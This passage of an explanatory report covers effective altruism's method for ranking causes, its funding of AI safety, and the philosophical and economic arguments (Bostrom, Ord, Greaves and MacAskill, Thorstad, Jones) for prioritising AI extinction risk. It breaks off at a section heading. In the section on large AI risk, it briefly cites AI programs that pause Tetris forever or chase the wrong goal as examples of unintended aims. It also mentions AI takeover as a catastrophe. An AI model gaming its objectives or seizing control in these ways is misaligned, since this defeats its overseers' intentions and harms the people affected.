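# Effective altruism and AI governance: its priorities, who supports them and why

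## Effective altruism and how it chooses problems

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of ideas that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with limited money and time. It grew out of charity research, because its founders wanted to know which aid programmes save the most lives per dollar. Effective altruists still pay for mosquito nets and vaccinations, but many now rank catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) among the world's most pressing problems. Donors with ties to the movement spend heavily on AI safety and on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use AI.

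### Origins and name

Effective altruism starts from a moral argument that predates the movement. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that it would be wrong to let a child drown in a pond to keep one's clothes clean, and that people in rich countries who decline to give a small sum to save a distant life are in much the same position. According to Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way*, a critical history, saving a life in the United States or Britain costs about 180 times as much as in the poorest countries. If that is even roughly right, the choice of where to give can matter more than the amount given.

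In about 2007, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a handful. Hassenfeld recalled its founding question in a GiveWell (2025) webinar: "Where should we give to do the most good for people in need?" In 2009, the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. In 2011, MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers and is named after the length of a working life.

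By then the two Oxford groups wanted a shared legal body and a word for the kind of person they hoped to recruit. "'Do-gooder' is the current term, and it sucks," MacAskill wrote to colleagues that October. After two months of brainstorming, they voted for the name "Centre for Effective Altruism" over options such as the Alliance for Rational Compassion. The label spread slowly. In *A Name for a Movement?* (2012), Kaufman listed "smart giving", "optimal philanthropy" and "efficient charity" as rivals and leaned towards "smart giving". Early in 2013 Kaufman added that the community seemed to have settled on "effective altruism".

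### The three-part test

Most donors start from a cause and look for good projects within it. Effective altruists try to compare causes first, a step they call cause prioritisation. For example, they ask whether the next million dollars would do more good against malaria, factory farming or AI risk.

They usually answer by looking at importance (how big the problem is), tractability (how solvable it is) and neglectedness (how little others already spend on it). The grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving devised the test, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns it into arithmetic. Importance becomes the good that solving the whole problem would do. Tractability becomes the fraction of the problem that a doubling of resources would solve. Neglectedness depends on present spending: the less there is, the larger the proportional increase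 that one extra dollar buys. The three multiply:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources per extra dollar)

The intermediate quantities cancel and leave good done per dollar. Two invented problems show how a smaller one can win.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
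| Gain from solving all of it | 100 million years of healthy life | 10 million years of healthy life |
| Share solved by doubling resources | 1% | 1% |
| Present annual spending | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Effect of doubling resources | 1 million healthy years for $10 billion | 100,000 healthy years for $100 million |
| Healthy years per extra $10,000 | 1 | 10 |

Problem B is ten times smaller than problem A, but an extra dollar does ten times more good there because problem B receives a hundredth of the funding. 80,000 Hours scores problems logarithmically, with two points for each factor of ten, so that users can add scores instead of multiplying. On its scales, problem A gets 18 points and problem B gets 20.

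Existing funding makes a problem a lower priority because funders tend to take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of resources produces about the same amount of progress. Solving the first extra 1% of problem B costs $100 million, the next 1% costs $200 million, and the one after that costs $400 million. Once annual spending on B reaches $1 billion, it no longer has an advantage over A.

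80,000 Hours acknowledges weaknesses in its method. Defining a problem narrowly can make it look better, so "malaria" scores better than "global health". People may also have good reasons for neglecting a problem, such as ageing, which many scientists believe is very hard to solve. Tractability is largely a matter of judgement when progress needs new techniques.

For AI, importance is the factor that matters most, because comparing a disease with a risk of extinction requires an exchange rate between them. In its rubric, 80,000 Hours treats a 1% reduction in the risk of extinction as equal to saving a billion years of healthy life every year, though it calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, in 2016 the organisation rated AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries,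 on its own baseline assumptions. Closing that gap would take a thousandfold change in the inputs, but many of the inputs are guesses, so the ranking is less robust than the gap suggests.

Whether AI still passes the test is now disputed. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), an attack from the socialist left, argues that it fails because nobody has a technical road map to safe AI, and because a field that includes Anthropic, an AI company that went public at around $1.5 trillion, can hardly count as neglected. But Anthropic's investors are mostly buying a share in AI products, whereas 80,000 Hours counts only the effort that people direct at the problem itself.

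But direct funding has also grown fast. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building (the courses, fellowships and institutes that create a community of specialists), with over $1 billion expected in 2026. On the 80,000 Hours scale, a rise in funding from $100 million to $1 billion lowers a problem's score by two points. A problem can score well without a road map to a full solution, because the test is what fraction of the problem a doubling of effort would solve. Nobody has a good way to measure that fraction for AI, so both sides can still defend their positions.

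### Expected value, existential risk and longtermism

The test is based on expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A project with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 100 lives, more than a project certain to save 50. 80,000 Hours scores a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a guaranteed 10% reduction in the problem, though it acknowledges that a risk-averse person might value the two differently.

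An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would probably not be an existential catastrophe, because the survivors could rebuild. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might be one, even if it killed no one.

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Its defenders argue that future people matter too and could vastly outnumber those alive today. They conclude that even a small reduction in existential risk may have greater expected value than a large, certain benefit now.

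A person can hold some of these ideas and not others. 80,000 Hours takes a longtermist view but tells readers with different values to use their own definition of importance. GiveWell applies cost-effectiveness analysis to global health. Quillette's essay praises that record at length and presents the longtermist turn as a betrayal of it. People can also worry about AI without adopting the method or the philosophy. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and probably few of them reached that view through expected-value calculations.

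Within the effective altruism movement, people's views on how to choose problems tend to correlate with the priority they give AI risk. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises a 2024 survey in which people who endorsed longtermism, or favoured efforts with a small chance of a very large benefit, gave AI risk a higher priority, while those who said they deferred to mainstream experts gave it a lower one.

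### Members, organisations and money

Effective altruism has no membership list. Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, describes tens of thousands of people who give to charities assessed by evaluators such as GiveWell, though a GiveWell donor need not identify with the movement. The best data on the committed core comes from the same 2024 survey, the latest in a series by the research group Rethink Priorities. Forlini reports that 70% of respondents lean left, 68.8% are men, 75% are white, and the average age is 32.4. Because respondents chose to take part, the survey probably underrepresents less involved people.

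The movement has no leader or spokesperson, according to the AFP report *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (eNCA, 2026). The Centre for Effective Altruism runs conferences and other programmes but does not direct anyone. Engagement with those programmes fell in 2023 and 2024, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been the movement's best-known donor. It then grew by 20–25% in 2025, according to the Centre's *Building sustainable momentum*.

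Effective altruism's money is far more concentrated than its people. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, counts more than 70 organisations that evaluate charities or raise funds for them, but Coefficient Giving and GiveWell account for about 80% of the money the whole network moves. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna supply most of Coefficient Giving's funds through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, directed over $1 billion that year, and Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, puts other donors' share at more than $200 million.

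Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in November 2026 that global health and development had for many years received "much more money than AI". Moore's rough estimates for 2025, made with help from an AI model, mostly support this.

| Share of money moved in 2025 | Global health | Catastrophic risks | Animal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | about 50% | about 30% | about 10% |
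| Coefficient Giving alone | about 35% | about 50% | about 10% |
| Everyone except Coefficient Giving | about 70% | about 10% | about 5% |
| Everyone except Coefficient Giving and GiveWell | about 40% | about 20% | about 10% |

The column for catastrophic risks includes pandemics, so AI's share is smaller still. At Coefficient Giving, however, long-term risk receives more than global health, and Jacobin's count makes the difference look larger. It found roughly $840 million in 2025 grants, of which nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risk and about $150 million to global health. Jacobin used a public grants database whose total is well below the $1 billion that Berger reports. Jacco, in *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, had the same problem with late and unpublished grants, and also had to avoid double-counting money that passes from Coefficient Giving through GiveWell.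 Either problem could produce a gap of this size. On both counts, long-term risk makes up the larger part of grantmaking by the movement's biggest funder.

Robinson's claim fits the past better than the present. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports $418 million in grants for 2025, only modestly more than Coefficient Giving's $351 million for AI safety. GiveWell expects a total near or above $1 billion for 2026, which would put the two about level. Much of the 2026 money for health also comes from Coefficient Giving, which raised its allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion in July. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) calls this a one-off surge. The surge is partly due to AI. Good Ventures expects that advanced AI, if all goes well, could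 make the world so much richer that health charities will need less later, which favours spending sooner.

Effective altruists divide their attention among causes more evenly than their money. Ballan reports that around 70% of survey respondents rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, and around 70% rated global health and poverty as highly. On average, respondents said the movement should give 35.0% of its resources to longtermist causes and 36.6% to near-term causes that help people. The most engaged members favoured 38.9% for longtermist causes and 29.6% for these near-term causes, so the people who run the organisations and attend the conferences probably care more about AI than the average donor does. Global health dominated the early surveys, but AI has risen steadily as a priority since it first appeared in them.

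### Neighbouring communities

Effective altruists and rationalists are distinct but overlapping groups, though outsiders often treat them as one. Rationalists share an interest in reasoning well, and many met through LessWrong, a website that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. Quillette notes that the LessWrong community embraced EA early on, but being a rationalist doesn't require giving anything away. The two communities' best-known figures, Yudkowsky and MacAskill, also disagree about AI. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions is that everyone on Earth dies. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, recounts that MacAskill found the arguments of Yudkowsky's later book on the subject disappointing.

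The AI safety field consists of the researchers and policy specialists who try to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes BlueDot, which trains newcomers, and the research organisation FAR.AI. Olvera, who has followed EA since 2017, thinks the field is turning into a separate movement because many people now join out of concern about AI rather than because of EA. This is an insider's impression, not based on a head count. Public argument tends to blur the difference between researchers who are effective altruists, those who hold grants from effective altruists, and those who simply agree with them about AI. A researcher can fit any one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

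AI ethics has a different history from effective altruism and is often hostile to it. People in the field concentrate on harm that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, intrusive surveillance and the poor treatment of workers who label training data. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021, is a leading figure in AI ethics and one of effective altruism's sharpest critics.

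## From 2003: the argument for putting small chances of catastrophe first

Effective altruists who rank AI above malaria usually rely on an argument older than their movement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a version of it in 2003, in a short paper about the cost of delaying space settlement. Other philosophers have since extended it, including two of the movement's founders, Toby Ord and William MacAskill. The argument has five premises:

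1. The future could hold a vast number of people.
2. Their lives count as much as the lives of people alive now.
3. Extinction would forfeit all of those lives.
4. People today can make extinction less likely.
5. The best choice is the one with the highest expected value.

Anyone who accepts all five premises should think that a tiny cut in the risk of extinction can do more good than saving a million people for certain. Every premise has critics. Some people who want far more spending on AI safety try to argue for it without the premises about future people.

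### How philosophers built the argument

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, should put reducing the risk that humanity never settles the stars ahead of settling them sooner. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. Reducing the risk still matters more than developing technology as fast as possible, because galaxies last for billions of years and people today could bring settlement forward by decades at most. Cutting the risk of never settling the stars by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

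Ten years later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom made the case without assuming space travel. Suppose Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. If each person lives for about a century, that makes 10^16 (ten million billion) future lives. Cutting extinction risk by one millionth of a percentage point would then save an expected 100 million lives. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, though he accepted that people have other moral aims too.

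The premise about what would be lost through extinction comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes. Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger, because survivors of the first could rebuild and civilisation might still have most of its history ahead of it.

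In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the probabilities of these dangers. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, report his estimates for the next hundred years as 10% for AI, around 3% for engineered pandemics and 0.1% for nuclear war. The estimate for nuclear war is so low because Ord counts only catastrophes from which humanity never recovers.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, then compared these causes with malaria nets. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter most in our most important decisions, such as how to spend charitable money or which career to choose. Greaves and MacAskill assumed that nets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. They estimated what $100 would do against three threats to humanity, using three guesses about the expected number of future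 people.

| Lives saved per $100 | 10^24 future people | 10^18 future people | 10^14 future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Malaria nets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The largest guess includes some chance that people settle other planets or that conscious digital minds exist, while the smallest is based on humanity staying on Earth for about a million years. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% chance of catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would remove 1% of that risk. This would lower the risk by 0.001 percentage points, which is worth a billion lives even on the smallest guess.

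In the right-hand column, only AI safety spending saves more lives per $100 than the nets, and AI is the threat with the weakest data. Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence for AI safety work. They also show that the result reverses if there are 10^14 future people, the risk from AI is 0.001%, and a billion dollars removes only 0.001% of that risk. In that case, $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.001 lives, fewer than the nets would. They call this combination of inputs unreasonable, but admit that the point is contentious.

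### One project, counted twice

Suppose a government spends $10 billion and lowers the risk of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000. With 8 billion people alive, it saves 800,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. GiveWell (2021) estimates, in figures last updated in November 2025, that saving a life costs about $5,500 with malaria nets and $4,000 with malaria medicine. If only people alive today count, the malaria charities save about two to three times as many lives per dollar.

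If we count Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, the same $10 billion saves a trillion lives in expectation, at one cent each. The project then does about half a million times as much good per dollar as a charity that saves a life for $5,000.

Both answers depend on the assumed cut in risk, which is invented. If the cut were ten times larger, the cost per living person saved would fall to $1,250, and the project would save lives for less than the malaria charities do. If it were ten times smaller, the cost would rise to $125,000. To match a charity that saves a life for $5,000, the project must lower the risk by 0.025 percentage points if only living people count, but by just 0.00000002 points if 10^16 future people count too. Someone who counts only living people therefore needs a fairly precise estimate of the cut, while someone who also counts future people could overestimate it a hundred thousandfold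 and still make the same choice.

The comparison for living people is rougher than the figures make it look. Malaria charities mostly save young children, who would lose more years of life than the average person would in a sudden extinction. But $10 billion is about seven times what GiveWell directed to its current top charities between 2009 and 2024, and the cheapest opportunities would run out long before the money did. GiveWell (2023) calls its own cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough" in a page on its methods updated in September 2026.

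### How much future a cut in risk buys

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that calculations like Bostrom's greatly exaggerate the value of reducing risk. One error he describes in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* is confusing the risk in one period with the total risk over all time. Bostrom credits a cut in risk of a millionth of a percentage point with the whole of the next billion years, but humanity gets those years only if it also survives every later century. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving all ten million centuries, humanity would have to keep the risk of extinction below about two in a million per century. Bostrom describes estimates of 10–20% for this century as fairly typical.

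Thorstad also objects that the usual calculations ignore background risk, the danger that remains after a project succeeds. If every century carries a 10% risk of extinction, humanity can expect about ten more centuries. At ten billion lives per century, that makes 100 billion future lives instead of 10^16, and the $10 billion project saves lives at $1,000 each. The project is then about five times as cost-effective as the malaria charities, rather than half a million times, and would be less cost-effective than they are if it cut the risk by only a tenth as much.

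If the risk of extinction will stay high in every later century, the future gained by saving humanity now is probably shorter, so saving it is worth less. This is odd because people usually think that a higher risk of extinction makes preventing it more urgent.

The usual reply is that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will fall once people learn to control dangerous technologies. Greaves and MacAskill add that an advanced AI system governing civilisation might last as long as civilisation itself, so one good or bad outcome could persist almost indefinitely. Even a 1% chance of Bostrom's full billion years is worth 10^14 lives, which would mean the project saves lives for a dollar each. Thorstad's objection therefore does not refute the argument, but it makes the conclusion depend on how likely a very long and safe future is, and there is hardly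 any evidence on that.

The argument also weakens as AI safety attracts more money. Greaves and MacAskill rely on AI safety being neglected, and noted that the only major foundation focused on it was spending under $30 million a year. That foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, expects to commit more than thirty times as much to AI safety and related work in 2026. If returns diminish as 80,000 Hours assumes, an extra dollar now does perhaps a thirtieth as much good as it did then. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, point out that the standard case for longtermism covers only a small set of risks, in a small set of decisions, at present levels of spending. That case can justify spending the next billion dollars on the far future without showing that society should devote most of its resources to it.

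### Whether possible people count

Many people feel no duty to bring happy people into existence. On what philosophers call a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone. On this view, extinction is bad for the people it kills, but not for the people who are never born because of it.

In 2003, Bostrom considered the view that only people already alive count. On this view, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. That would be a very large disaster, but in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. Someone who held this view should therefore treat extinction as very important but not completely dominating, and choose between causes by detailed calculation.

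Greaves and MacAskill reply that many AI catastrophes would still leave a large future population. An AI system that took control might create a huge number of digital minds. An AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or small group uses AI to seize lasting, unaccountable power, could leave billions of people under permanent tyranny. Preventing such catastrophes would therefore make future lives better without creating extra ones. This reply works for many theories that give no weight to creating people, but not for stricter ones that treat two futures as incomparable when different individuals live in them.

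Discounting threatens the argument more directly. Economists often give less weight to benefits the later they arrive, partly because people prefer good things sooner. If a life counted for 1% less with every year of delay, a life a thousand years from now would count for less than one twenty-thousandth of a life today, and almost all of the 10^16 would disappear. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest discount of this kind would defeat their argument, but reply that nearly all moral philosophers reject discounting well-being merely because it comes later. Economists are more divided. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of specialists in which 38% agreed with a rate of zero.

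Some moral theories also hold that tiny benefits to many people cannot add up to outweigh a large benefit to one. A donation to AI safety barely changes any single person's prospects, whereas a malaria net may save a particular child. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the same reasoning would excuse people from voting or from fighting in a just war. But they admit that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people, as the choice between causes might. In *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, Heikkinen (2022) disputes their claim that strong longtermism fits a wide range of such theories.

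### Whether anyone can tell what helps

People who want to improve the far future may not know how, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, because the benefits of science had not occurred to them. People today could be missing something just as important.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that people have to decide using what they know at the time, and can set aside some probability for possibilities nobody has thought of. Completely unpredictable effects should roughly cancel out when people compare two options. Work on AI safety also has an intended effect, and the two philosophers think assuming that it is as likely to backfire as to succeed is too pessimistic.

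This reply is more convincing for asteroids than for AI. Looking for an asteroid doesn't make it more likely to hit the Earth. But research that makes AI systems more reliable also makes them easier to sell, which could speed up their development. If a project might either raise or lower the risk, a vast future multiplies the possible harm as well as the possible good. Donors would then need evidence that the project helps on balance, however many people might live in the future.

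Greaves and MacAskill also suggest that donors could fund research into what works or save money until better options appear, so longtermists who are unsure about today's AI projects still have alternatives.

### Fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

An awkward feature of expected value is that a large enough prize can outweigh any improbability. Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) illustrates this with a robbery. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back with a much larger reward. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie, but however small a probability he gives the promise, the mugger can offer a reward large enough to compensate. Pascal wants to maximise expected value, so he hands over the wallet.

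Decision theorists use "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good always beats a certain modest good. In an example from Greaves and MacAskill, someone can save a thousand lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times more lives in expectation, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let a thousand people die.

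Rejecting fanaticism is difficult, as Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas explain in a 2020 paper on tiny probabilities and enormous values. Someone who is certain to save 1,000 lives could accept a probability of success 1% lower than before in exchange for saving ten times as many lives, then make the same trade again and again. Each trade looks good, but after about 2,750 of them, the chance of saving anyone is one in a trillion.

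Someone with consistent preferences who prefers the result of each swap to what came before must prefer the final gamble to the certain rescue. They can avoid this by refusing one of the swaps, however many more lives it would save. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory with this implication timid. The remaining option is to accept circular preferences, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that people who reject fanaticism may also have to let their choices depend on distant events they cannot affect, including how well life went in ancient Egypt. These arguments show that every theory of tiny probabilities has a strange consequence, but not that fanaticism is the least strange option. Greaves and MacAskill list fanaticism among the weakest points in their case.

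Greaves and MacAskill also doubt that the problem applies to society as a whole. People wear a seat belt on a 500-mile drive to reduce a risk of death of about one in a million, and nobody considers them fanatics. On the paper's assumptions, spending $1 billion on AI safety has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting catastrophe. An individual who donates $10,000 has only a one-in-ten-billion chance of making the difference, and people rarely act on such odds in ordinary life. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, likewise suggest that the standard case may be more robust for institutions than for individuals.

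### If the risk from AI is large

Many people who work on AI safety say their argument doesn't rely on tiny probabilities, because the risk from AI is not tiny. Ord's 10% estimate is the product of a 50% chance that AI with human-level general abilities arrives by 2120 and a 20% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley say their own estimate is close to Ord's.

Shulman and Thornley argue that AI systems can acquire aims their makers did not intend. They cite a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. Another program learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the program kept heading right. Such examples make the danger plausible, but they can't establish whether its probability is 10% or 1%. Researchers surveyed also give estimates of several per cent, but these too are judgements.

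A large risk of catastrophe also doesn't mean a large chance of preventing it. If $1 billion averts 1% of AI catastrophes and the risk is 10%, the money has a one-in-1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. A donor who gives $10,000 has a one-in-100-million chance. That is a hundred times better than on the 0.1% risk that Greaves and MacAskill assume, and some people vote in national elections with a similar chance of changing the result, but the donor will still almost certainly change nothing. On Ord's estimate, the case for government action is therefore easier to defend against the charge of fanaticism than the case for small donations.

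### Counting only living citizens

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They apply cost-benefit analysis, a standard method for deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost, to disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people.

They take Ord's figures of 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics, and add 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17% over a century, or 1.85% over a decade. At least five in every nine people would die in such a disaster. The average American therefore has about a 1% chance of being killed by one in the next ten years, which is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

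Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of American precautions that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. They assume it would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. US agencies already put a dollar value on saving a life, based on how much people pay for safety or how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. The Department of Transportation's figures range from about $7 million to $16.5 million per life.

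At $7 million a life, the package is worth $1.27 trillion. Agencies discount future benefits, and a rate of 7% a year for ten years reduces the total to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley consider a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points more realistic. With that reduction, the Department of Transportation's main figure of $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

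The argument's weak point is its estimate of how much the package would reduce risk. Shulman and Thornley defend the estimate by asking readers to imagine many versions of our world and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, so a modest error in the estimate could reverse the result.

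AI safety and governance receive at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion itemised in Shulman and Thornley's package, and most of the rest goes to defences against pandemics. They show that the pandemic measures would pay for themselves even if they prevented only disasters like COVID-19, which happen about once a century. There is no comparable record of AI disasters. The $10 billion for AI would also pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000. That is a small reduction, but nobody has measured whether any AI programme achieves it.

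Cost-benefit analysis can show that a government should spend more on AI safety without showing that a philanthropist should choose AI over malaria. The earlier $10 billion project, which lowers extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points, saves 33,000 American lives in expectation. That is about $300,000 per life, far less than the $7 million a government pays to save a life on the roads. If everyone alive is counted, the cost falls to $12,500 per life, but malaria charities save a life for about $5,000.

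Shulman and Thornley also think that governments should not adopt the longtermist argument, because it demands too much. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a government would have to cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for even minuscule reductions in risk. It would also have to build underground colonies whose permanently isolated residents could restart civilisation, and voters would reject such policies. They believe that a policy guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one, and that governments could add shelters and similar projects when citizens are willing to pay for them.

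### Economic models of AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) asks the same question about AI alone. He starts from the value US policymakers place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

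Jones then builds a model in a draft from March 2025. In the baseline, AI poses a one-time extinction risk of 1% after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. The model's recommended spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

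Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. When the risk varied between 0% and 2%, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. With a risk of 0.1% and the other inputs unchanged, the best amount was zero.

These percentages look too high given the model's own inputs. US GDP is about $85,000 per person, so spending 15.8% of it a year for ten years comes to roughly $134,000 each. That spending lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The equations appear to count the benefit of ten years of spending but only one year of its cost in lost consumption. With all ten years of cost counted, even the first dollar spent would produce less than a dollar of benefit at a 1% risk, unless the spending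 worked better than the baseline assumes. Jones's published chapter still concludes that most scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year.

Despite this problem, the simple sum still holds, and Americans should be willing to pay up to $100,000 each to eliminate a 1% risk of death. How much they should actually spend depends on what the money can achieve. On Jones's baseline assumption, the first $1 billion would save about 40 American lives in expectation, at around $25 million each. Greaves and MacAskill suppose that $1 billion would avert 1% of AI catastrophes, which would save 33,000 American lives at about $30,000 each. The two assumptions differ by a factor of around 800, and neither comes from data.

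Counting only living people also makes AI's benefits to them more important. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster economic growth. Suppose advanced AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% annual risk of extinction. If people keep gaining substantially from extra income as they get richer, they should run the AI for 40 years. They become 55 times richer if they survive, but there is a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. If the value of extra income falls faster, they should stop after four and a half years and accept a total risk of 4%. At an annual risk of 2%, they should not start.

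The one major exception is when AI also cures diseases and extends lives. Jones finds that large risks can then be worth taking even for cautious people, because the gain and the loss are both years of life. Bostrom made a similar point in 2003, arguing that someone who cares only about living people has a reason to want faster progress, since those people may die of old age before it can help them. Leaving out future generations makes AI safety easier to defend to taxpayers, but it can also favour building AI sooner. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds the options of pausing AI to work on safety and of economic growth without AI, which weakens the case for accepting high risks.

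### What follows at three levels of risk

How much of the argument a person needs depends on how large they think the risk is. The table assumes that $10 billion removes 1% of whatever extinction risk exists, a tenth of the reduction Greaves and MacAskill suppose.

| Risk of extinction | Cost per life, everyone alive | Cost per life, Americans only | Cost per life, 10^16 future people |
|---|---|---|---|
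| 10% | $1,250 | $30,000 | a tenth of a cent |
| 0.1% | $125,000 | $3 million | 10 cents |
| One in a billion | $125 billion | $3 trillion | $100,000 |

If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the argument doesn't need to count future people. Counting only people alive today, the project would be expected to save more lives per dollar than malaria charities, and it easily passes the US government's test. A critic has to dispute either the 10% figure or the claim that $10 billion can remove a hundredth of that risk.

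At 0.1%, whether to fund the project depends on who is paying. A government that values its citizens' lives at $7 million or more should still fund it, though the benefits only narrowly exceed the cost if it applies a 7% discount rate over ten years. A donor who wants to save as many living people as possible should give to malaria charities, which save a life for about 1/25 of the cost. The donor would have reason to prefer AI safety only if they also counted future generations, and the choice would then depend on Thorstad's question of how long humanity will last.

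At one in a billion, the project fails both tests for living people. It loses to malaria charities even with 10^16 future people, and wins only if the future is far larger, such as the 10^24 people in Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate. A donor who relies on a future that large is in much the same position as Pascal with the mugger. But such a low probability would be hard to justify for AI because, as Bostrom points out, when an analysis puts the probability of a disaster extremely low, the chance that the analysis is seriously mistaken may be much greater than that probability.

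## 2011 to 2021: the first technology donors and the institutes they paid for

In 2011, philosophers were defending the argument for putting existential risk first, but the cause had very little funding. Over the next ten years, a few people who had made fortunes in software paid for research institutes at Oxford, Cambridge, Berkeley and Georgetown. The largest of these donors also gave $30 million to OpenAI, which was itself trying to build advanced AI. The donors explained their gifts more by how powerful AI might become than by the number of future people.

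### What persuaded the donors

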